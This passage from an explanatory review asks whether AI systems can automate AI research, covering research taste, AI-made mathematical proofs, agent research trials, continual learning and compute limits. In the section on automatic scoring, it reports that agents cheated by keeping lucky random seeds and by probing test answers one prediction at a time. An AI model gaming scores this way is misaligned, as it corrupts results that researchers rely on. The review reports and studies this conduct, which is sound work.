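| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every criterion. They ended up scoring slightly lower than the human ideas, but with each idea counted once, the final differences were not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas were overrated at first, but not whether they were worse than the human ones. It also suggests that experts are poor at judging ideas in advance, because their scores before the work mostly correlated only weakly with the scores afterwards.

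Judging each idea in this study took a researcher about a hundred hours of work, followed by four or five reviews, which is far too slow and expensive to use as a reward in ordinary training. That fits the sceptics' explanation of why models might propose ideas that sound good but don't work. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so the result is only weak evidence about the ideas that current models propose.

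### New results in mathematics

Mathematics provides a cleaner test of novelty, since a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written, but someone has to check that the problem was open. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from the list associated with Paul Erdős. The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* that the model had found existing solutions that the list's keeper had missed.

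The results of 2026 are much harder to dismiss. In May, an AI generated a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct but have learned very little from it.

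On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. The article also reports that OpenAI revised 14 others, some only to make their statements clearer.

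Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry. According to 72news.ru's summary of a Financial Times article (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, which had not yet passed review.

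Even a computer check has limits. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

Unless a large share of these proofs fail, it is hard to maintain that models can only repeat what people have already worked out. A sceptic can still distinguish a new result from an idea that changes how other people work. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper could help the field after serious rewriting, but that it doesn't yet teach mathematicians much. Two mathematicians who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas,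 which the company denied. In October, OpenAI also claimed to have made part of Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, mathematically rigorous. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, reviews the material and finds few of the new ideas that the problem requires.

A more recent claim might weaken this distinction. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had used Claude to obtain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers. 72news.ru repeats a newspaper report that researchers have verified the proof. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called it largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people created. Most human proofs do too, so her point is weak evidence against the model's originality.

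The manuscripts may also contain evidence about taste. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, suggesting that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. It also has not published the model's failures, which the company says number in the thousands. If that means at least 2,000, the model succeeded on no more than about one problem in six. Without the list of failures, outsiders cannot tell whether the model chose problems well or just tried many.

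Proofs are also unusually easy to check. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. AI research has no program like Lean that can check whether a training method will still work at a hundred times the scale. The manuscripts are therefore strong evidence that models can produce new results when a program can reject wrong answers, but weaker evidence about research without such a check.

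### Choosing between ideas

A researcher who can run only some of her experiments needs to know which are likely to work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict this. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and asked models to predict which method had won on more benchmarks without seeing the results. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance until the team trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs. With that training and a tool for finding related papers, it got 77% of 1,585 newer pairs right.

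The untrained models may have more ability than their scores suggest. Each model judged every pair twice, once with the ideas in each order, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong, so random guessing would score 25% rather than 50%.

The comparison with people uses only 45 pairs of ideas, all about language processing. A majority vote of five experts picked the winner in 22 of them, while the trained system picked it in 29. When Wen and colleagues counted only the best-performing expert on each topic, the experts got 27 right, so the system's lead shrank to two pairs. On 33 pairs that involved unpublished ideas, the system was right 21 times, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The 77% accuracy on the large test set is much stronger evidence, and it held up in checks for shortcuts such as favouring the newer idea.

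This result counts against the claim that models can't learn to tell good ideas from bad ones, although it covers only part of taste. The system was given two ideas people had already written out, for a goal people had already chosen. It could learn from 6,000 examples because researchers had run the experiments and published the scores, which made success checkable. No such record exists for ideas whose value emerges over years. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar finding, with small trained models matching or beating frontier models. It does not establish how much their rankings would help in choosing which ideas to pursue.

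Because models can't yet make these choices, people supplied much of the taste behind the AI Scientist, Sakana's paper-writing system. Sakana's team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a 2025 AI conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But according to Wen and colleagues, the team had picked the three by hand from 256 candidates because AI judges were often unreliable. The papers' success couldn't be checked quickly, and reviewers' verdicts are a noisy measure of it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. One acceptance out of three at a workshop, where the bar is lower, is therefore weak evidence of a system's ability to do research.

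### Changing course when a project fails

Kirgis and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whole research projects. They obtained two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and gave the central question of each to an AI agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and a separate GPU budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

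One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors had given a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a "weak accept". Most had also expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical problem themselves except for one bug in the agent software.

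The graders found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first approaches, but the agents abandoned these hypotheses after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but settled on one after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches in fourteen hours, mostly after tests on artificially altered data. With more than 100 hours left, it began a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

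Each agent could also get criticism by sending drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, so they could have started again.

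These logs support the claim about changing course much better than the other two. It is less clear whether the AI reviewers could tell good research from bad. Both papers were poor, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty.

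Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own answers, which they had spent months on. The instructions required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have pushed one towards its negative result. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near, and they warn that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation.

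A second run, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, suggests that the failures aren't specific to one model. It produced another weak paper with no new contribution, although it used real data where the Claude agent had relied on altered data. It also managed its budget badly, but in a different way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. In earlier trials without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers, so at least some of what developers are improving does help with such projects, though the study can't show how quickly performance is improving.

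Success on these projects could not be checked quickly, because grading depended on people who knew the question deeply. The agents failed, as the sceptics' argument implies they would on this kind of research.

### Research with an automatic score

Agents do far better when a program can score each attempt. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Anthropic's models the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only the error-prone labels of a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

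Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and got a score back immediately, which allowed both rapid progress and cheating. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Some worked out test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another method failed on coding. The team tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

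People still contributed to the choice of ideas. Agents did much better when the team gave each one a different, loosely worded research direction. Without assigned directions, they quickly converged on a few approaches.

Anthropic's next experiment, in August, tested the value of human ideas more directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip and was then scored automatically on several benchmarks. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 proposals covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven.

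The people could not test and revise their proposals, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. The experiment therefore compares informed judgement with trial and error, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. It does show that judgement achieved little without feedback. On three of the seven problems, no human proposal that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. The scoring was harsh, because a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero, but the agents faced the same rule.

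Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human proposals and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human proposals didn't help. An experienced researcher's first idea therefore does not seem to be the bottleneck on problems like these. But the researchers had chosen the problems, selected the benchmarks and checked that they measured something worthwhile, which also takes taste.

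### Whether volume can replace taste

Anthropic's results suggest that AI systems could manage without much taste if they can try enough ideas. If each idea has a chance $p$ of working and each test costs $c$, the expected cost of finding one that works is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{c}{p}.$$

Suppose good taste raises $p$ from 1% to 5%, so that the expected number of tests falls from 100 to 20. This saves $800 if each test costs $10, which a company would hardly notice, but $80 million if each test costs $1 million.

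Wen and colleagues at Anthropic say that, if only results count, it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity. The August experiment is stronger evidence for volume than for diversity. The range of the agents' ideas stayed roughly flat or narrowed slightly while their scores rose, and agents that explored more widely did not do better.

Models might also learn research taste from experiments that take little compute. Automated researchers record every dead end, including the failures that published papers leave out. A batch of 150 scored methods contains 11,175 possible pairs, more than the 6,000 from which GPT-4.1 learned to predict winners. Pairs from a single problem are much less varied than pairs from thousands of papers, but agents could produce such batches for many problems at once.

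Sceptics answer that the most important decisions in AI research concern large training runs, which are few and expensive. Neither volume nor taste learned from small experiments will help with these decisions unless small results carry over to large models. The evidence on this is mixed. The April method gave no clear benefit on a production model. The August methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger, though the original models were small. In an early trial, agents using Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 until it scored nearly as well as the released model on the ten behaviours. Anthropic did not test whether such gains survive extensive later training.

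Trying many methods also requires a check that a method can't pass by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random error, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues guarded against this with a benchmark that the agents never saw. For research without a clear measure of success, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that neither people nor agents may notice systematic errors, so doing more research could increase confidence without adding knowledge.

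How much this matters for forecasts depends on how much of AI development can be scored reliably, as training speed, prediction error and benchmark results can. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan, two of Kirgis's coauthors, expect rapid gains on such measures but doubt that these would lead to explosive progress. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions. Wen and colleagues expect that the scarce skill in AI safety research will become designing evaluations that agents can work towards without exploiting their flaws. In METR's November tests, models showed little skill at designing evaluations.

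## Continual learning as a missing ability

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after training. New members of a research team, for example, usually become more useful over their first months as they learn which datasets have faults, which experiments failed last year, and why. Present language models mostly lack this ability, and several prominent critics doubt that AI systems can replace workers until they have it. If they are right, excellent research taste would not be enough for an AI system to replace a researcher, because it would still start every project without the knowledge it gained on earlier ones.

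### How models take in experience

Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Anything the model gets from a user or from its own experiments has to enter through the context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once. The model can still learn a lot from that text. If a user rewrites three of its clumsy paragraphs, its fourth may well be better. This is called in-context learning. It changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights, and the improvement disappears when the session ends.

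Developers have added ways to carry information over. An agent can write notes to a file, search a store of old conversations, or compact a long session into a summary and continue from it. All of these put text back into the context window. Further training would change the model's weights instead, but it can damage skills the model already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Weights and context also differ in how much detail they hold. In his October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text. Its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes for each token in the context window, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. He thinks that people move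 the day's experience into long-term memory while they sleep, and that language models have no equivalent.

### Why a forgetful assistant might not replace a worker

Patel had made the best-known version of the argument in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and picking out clips, and rated them 5 out of 10. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, but he had no way to help a model improve like this. He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away, and handing the next student written notes on what went wrong.

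Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work. In one of his examples, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo an optimisation it had worked out with him, because the summary of their session left out the reason for it. An AI researcher with this fault would keep repeating failed experiments. But software engineering is mostly text, and Patel expected text summaries to work worst in other fields. AI research is also mostly text and code, so by his reasoning it should be one of the easier jobs to do with written memory.

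Karpathy lists continual learning among several things that agents need before they can work like an employee or intern. He expects this to take about a decade, basing the estimate on intuition from some 15 years in the field. His evidence about research comes from building nanochat, a small, complete ChatGPT clone. The models kept trying to replace his custom routine for synchronising graphics chips with the standard one. He concluded that models are poor at code nobody has written before, and that this lengthens his timelines for AI research. However, the models had his code in context, so the failure came more from training habits that overrode the context than from a lack of memory between sessions. He was also judging 2025 models. His 2026 agent, which edits training code in a loop, suggests that he has since found at least some of this work suitable for AI.

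Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, goes further. In Patel's *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he argues that the world is too big for training to anticipate what a worker will meet in a particular job, so learning has to continue during the work and update the model's weights. Patel summarizes this as a claim that language models will need a new architecture however much companies scale them. Applied to research, the argument implies that a model trained on every published paper would still not know a particular laboratory's code, chips and half-finished models. Such knowledge can save a lot of time. METR found that outside contractors took far longer than maintainers to change its internal code.

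Sutton thinks the problem can be solved, and in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His new company, Oak Lab, depends on that being true, because he co-founded it to build agents that learn continuously.

### Transfer to messy tasks

A related doubt is whether skills learned on tidy training tasks carry over to messy ones. Cotra and Narayanan debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations. In his view, this limits the speed of progress because such experience accumulates slowly and people don't like being guinea pigs. Mistakes also matter more in some tasks than in others, since a shopping agent's mistake costs money while a user can ignore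 a bad paragraph in a research report.

Cotra thought that practice on games, code and simulations might greatly reduce the need for real experience. In her example, 10 million rounds of video games might cut the data needed to train a model to work as a lawyer or machine learning engineer from 10 million real examples to 10,000. She attributed much of the unreliability of AI agents to their weakness at noticing their own errors and learning from few examples. If models reached human level at both, they might become reliable without extensive practice in each job.

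They largely agreed on what would count as evidence. Narayanan said he would be most convinced if someone developed a real-world skill, such as planning weddings, mostly in a laboratory. He would also change his views substantially if records from inside AI companies showed staff deferring to AI systems across broad areas of work.

Narayanan's speed limit seems weakest for AI research. There, the system has to learn inside the company that builds it, the company can record everything, and a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time. Cotra feared that companies would concentrate AI on AI research, so that the rest of the world saw little change until late. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed much of the learning has to happen through deployment. Claude "leads" a growing share of Anthropic's research, which is a step towards Cotra's scenario, but people still supervise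 that work, so it falls short of the deference Narayanan had in mind.

### Ways around the problem

The simplest reply is that written memory may be enough. *When Memories Get Good*, a LessWrong post, expects notes and better use of long contexts to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough. It points out that earlier models tended to bring up notes where they didn't belong, and that Kimi K2.5 still did so while Claude ignored the same irrelevant note. *Why We Need Continual Learning*, from the venture capital firm a16z, reports the opposing argument that in-context learning works when pieces of the answer already exist somewhere, but not for knowledge too tacit to write down or for real discoveries, such as new mathematics. The mathematical proofs of 2026 weaken that last example, at least if the models produced them with fixed weights.

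Companies could also retrain models often. One of the people behind *AI 2027* replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that developers might fine-tune their models on recent on-the-job data every week, and eventually every day. He put the chance of flexible online learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, at 50%. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* objects that training a monthly release on records of successful coding sessions is not the same as having an agent that learns. It grants that such releases might still be very powerful coding agents, which would be enough to bring an automated coder closer.

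The gap between 2028 and 2032 comes mostly from a disagreement about whether automated research or continual learning will come first. The *AI 2027* author expects automated coding to speed up research, which then produces continual learning within months. But if automating the rest of research requires continual learning, people will have to develop it while they are still doing much of the work.

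Another commenter on the essay denied that AI research needs human-like learning on the job. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and at learning from few examples, but that these were differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also argued that AI systems can compensate with more training. He estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations of computation, while training runs were approaching 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as much. All copies of a model also share what it learned in training. He therefore expected full automation of AI research before AI could learn as efficiently as the best people.

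He also noted that agents in June 2025 failed to match what people could do in three hours of software work, which is too short a time for a lack of months of experience to be the main limit. This point has weakened as agents' time horizons have passed twelve hours. The longer the tasks that models can otherwise manage, the more likely their inability to learn on the job is to become the limit.

Patel restated his case in December, in a passage reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He described companies paying for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers or Excel. He argued that if models will soon learn such things on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, artificial general intelligence is not imminent. This argument is weaker for a single occupation. A company might automate AI research by training models in advance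 for that one job, which AI companies know better than any other.

### Tests of learning from experience

Cotra complained in 2025 that she could find no good measure of how well models learn from few examples, since it is hard to confirm that they don't already know the material. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by building tasks around facts that no model could have seen in training. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure labels. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars, and tables are renamed halfway through. An agent that learns should need fewer queries as it goes on.

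Each system does the tasks once with its earlier experience and once without. The benchmark reports the share of the possible improvement that experience delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 15 of a possible 60 points. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, had an average gain of 25.4% across six kinds of task. Most of the clear learning came in sales forecasting and radio monitoring. On the software engineering task, which is closest to AI research, it did about equally well with and without experience.

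Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the plain history works better than special memory systems. That holds for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose gain fell to 18.2% when it had to keep its own notes. But with GPT-5.4, one memory system matched the plain history on gain (20.2% against 20.1%). Several systems also kept early mistaken beliefs after feedback contradicted them.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on professional tasks with five levels, where agents must pass each level to reach the next. The best system cleared 47.7% of levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level would do about as well without learning anything, clearing about 46% of levels and finishing 24% of tasks, so these scores alone are weak evidence of whether the system learned.

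The most direct evidence about research is *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026), which tested five agents on sequences of three to five related machine learning problems, most with a 30-minute limit. One version of each agent kept its conversation, files and results from earlier problems, and the other started afresh each time. Qin and colleagues scored solutions on a hidden test. They measured both the final score and speed, which they calculated as the average, over the whole time limit, of the agent's best score so far. On a 30-minute problem, an agent that reaches its final score of 80 after 3 minutes gets 72 for speed, and one that takes 15 minutes gets 40.

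| Model | Final score, starting afresh | Change in final score with experience | Change in speed measure with experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

Experience gave the agents an average lead of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but the lead shrank to 1.2 points by the end. After adjusting for how early and how good each agent's first solution was, Qin and colleagues found that none of the experienced agents improved faster than its fresh counterpart. Some of the smaller speed gains may be noise, since repeated runs with GPT-5.6 Sol varied by up to 7.1 points.

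A follow-up on one sequence tested written notes by giving fresh agents summaries of earlier experiments, summaries from an unrelated sequence, or nothing. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated notes improved the final results about as much as the relevant ones. In one case, very specific notes led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of model.

None of these results cover methods that change a model's weights during use. In test-time training, for instance, a model takes small training steps on its current input. Sparse memory fine-tuning updates only a small part of the network to limit forgetting. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that such methods may be closer to working than most people assume. But as Asawa and colleagues point out, researchers have tested them on measures like prediction error and how well they insert new facts, which don't show whether a system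 gets better at a job by doing it.

Developers have published little evidence on whether their models can learn continually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of "some evidence" on continual learning. Success rates on OpenAI's internal research tasks rose during 2026, but the company was also replacing its models, so the rise doesn't show that any one model learned from its work.

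### Whether the bottleneck still holds

Developers have worked around the bottleneck for short research tasks with an automatic score. A fresh agent can relearn most of what it needs within half an hour, so forgetting adds some time but has little effect on quality. Missing experience also doesn't explain why the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study handled their projects badly, since each worked on a single project for at most six days.

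Relearning takes more time as experiments get longer. If a fault appears only three weeks into a training run, a fresh agent can't rediscover it in an afternoon. A note about the fault could help, but only if someone recognised that the fault mattered and the agent later used the note properly, and current agents use notes unreliably. For projects that last months, the bottleneck may still exist, and no published test is long enough to tell. Even *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), with sequences of 100 subtasks, is much shorter than a year in a research job.

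There is less evidence that the bottleneck itself has narrowed. In Qin and colleagues' study, the final scores of the two strongest models fell slightly with experience, although these models had less room to improve. In his December update for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted that companies would release early versions of continual learning in 2026, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

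A company could test whether the lack of continual learning is still a bottleneck by running an agent on a six-month project and allowing no changes to the model's weights except those the agent makes as it learns. At the end, it would give the same new problems to that agent, to a fresh copy of the original model with access to the project's code, and to a person who had joined on the first day. If the experienced agent beat the fresh copy, and its lead had grown each month, the bottleneck would have eased. If the fresh copy did as well as the experienced agent and the person, the company would have worked around the bottleneck. If the person clearly beat both agents on problems where knowledge of the project mattered, the bottleneck would remain.

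## Compute, diminishing returns and the slowest step

An AI system with good research taste and a lasting memory would still have to wait for its experiments to finish. Experiments need chips, large training runs take months, and discoveries tend to get harder after a field has made the easy ones. These limits don't depend on what models can do, and they mainly affect how fast research would progress after AI had taken it over, and less when that happens.

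### The part that doesn't speed up

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight for coding and analysis and two for a training run. If AI does the coding and analysis 20 times faster, those eight weeks shrink to 0.4, but the training run still takes two. The project now takes 2.4 weeks, so it is only about 4.2 times faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the general result. If a share $p$ of the work runs $s$ times faster and the rest is unchanged, then

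$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}.$$

| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall, if that share runs 20 times faster | Overall, if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |

Raising the automated share of research from 80% to 95% helps more than making the first 80% instantaneous. Fast coding may therefore speed up research less than one might expect. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, doubts that Anthropic's research would necessarily go twice as fast if its staff could get all the code they wanted instantly. By Amdahl's law, it would do so only if coding had taken at least half of the research time.

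The law is too pessimistic because it assumes that the project stays the same. A researcher whose code takes no time to write might replace the two-week training run with fifty short ones and learn more from them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to algorithms. If two procedures each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by only 45%. Progress may be rapid while AI improves the first procedure, but it stalls unless AI can improve the second as well. Some procedures also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

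### Five frictions

Chan, Winter and colleagues consider whether frictions like these would prevent an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone, with roughly the same chips.

| Friction | Would it prevent an explosion? | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Probably not | Limited historical data and simplified models |
| Compute for experiments | Unclear | Mixed evidence on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models |
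| Training data | Depends on the field | AI systems can test changes to AI quickly, but results in fields such as biology are slower and costlier |
| Tasks that resist automation | Not necessarily, if automation is fast enough | Theory, with no data on which tasks will resist |
| Slow processes | Unknown | No direct evidence |

The conclusion about tasks that resist automation comes from a model in which AI automates both hardware and software research, so it is less reassuring if AI automates only software research. Training is a slow process, but developers can keep improving a model after its main training run instead of starting again, and more efficient training would reach a given level of ability sooner. Nobody knows the limits of either method.

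Chan and colleagues are most confident about diminishing returns, but their conclusion assumes that no other bottleneck appears. A shortage of compute for experiments could change it.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

Suppose AI gives a company a million extra researchers but no extra chips for experiments. The researchers might design experiments more carefully, discard weak ideas sooner and learn more from small runs. Or they might produce ideas faster than the company can test them with the chips it has.

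Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute, and companies respond by using 20% more compute per researcher, $\sigma$ is 2. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research speed however many researchers there are. In the standard formula, if the two inputs start with equal weight, unlimited researchers can multiply the speed by at most

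$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

| $\sigma$ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 512 |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates a ceiling of about 30 for $\sigma = 0.83$. The ceiling is very sensitive to $\sigma$, and it also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of two thirds, the ceiling at the same $\sigma$ would be below 8.

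Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure $\sigma$ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They examined how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute, using 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They did this in two ways and reached opposite conclusions.

In the first version, the input is raw compute and the estimate of $\sigma$ is 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. In the second, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models, and the estimate is −0.10. A negative $\sigma$ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

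The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, wages fell as a share of research spending. If the relevant input is raw compute, companies shifted spending towards the input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. If it is frontier-sized experiments, companies spent a growing share on the input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

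If the first version is right, many automated researchers could set off an explosion, as long as new ideas don't become too hard to find. If the second is right, an explosion would require returns so high that even a fixed human staff could produce ever-faster progress. Whitfill and Wu consider returns that high fairly implausible.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't distort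 the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell to 0.89, which makes the inputs complements. But at 0.89 with equal weights, the maximum speed-up is still more than 300-fold, so compute might not limit progress for a long time.

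A better answer depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Scaling laws show that some of these predictions are possible, although Kaplan and colleagues' small runs also led to bad advice about model size. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier size were informative enough, a company could run a thousand times as many, but this would be a one-time gain. To escape the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second version, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as the largest models grew.

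### Returns to research effort

Diminishing returns are a separate problem, which would exist even if compute for experiments were unlimited. A researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago now takes an afternoon, partly because of shared code. Yet the field's progress has been roughly steady over that time. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that AI research has needed more and more effort to keep up its pace.

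Once AI does all the research, better software can supply the extra effort, because more efficient models allow the same chips to run more AI researchers. The returns to research effort, $r$, show whether this is enough. Doubling the research effort eventually multiplies software efficiency by $2^r$. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, software quality $A$ grows as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

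Here $E$ is research labour, $\lambda$ is how much extra labour helps at any moment, and $\beta$ is how quickly ideas get harder to find. After full automation, $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, so the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, continues at a constant rate if $r$ equals 1, and slows down if $r$ is below 1.

The table starts with a doubling that takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for software's contribution to training efficiency, and sets $\beta$ to 1.

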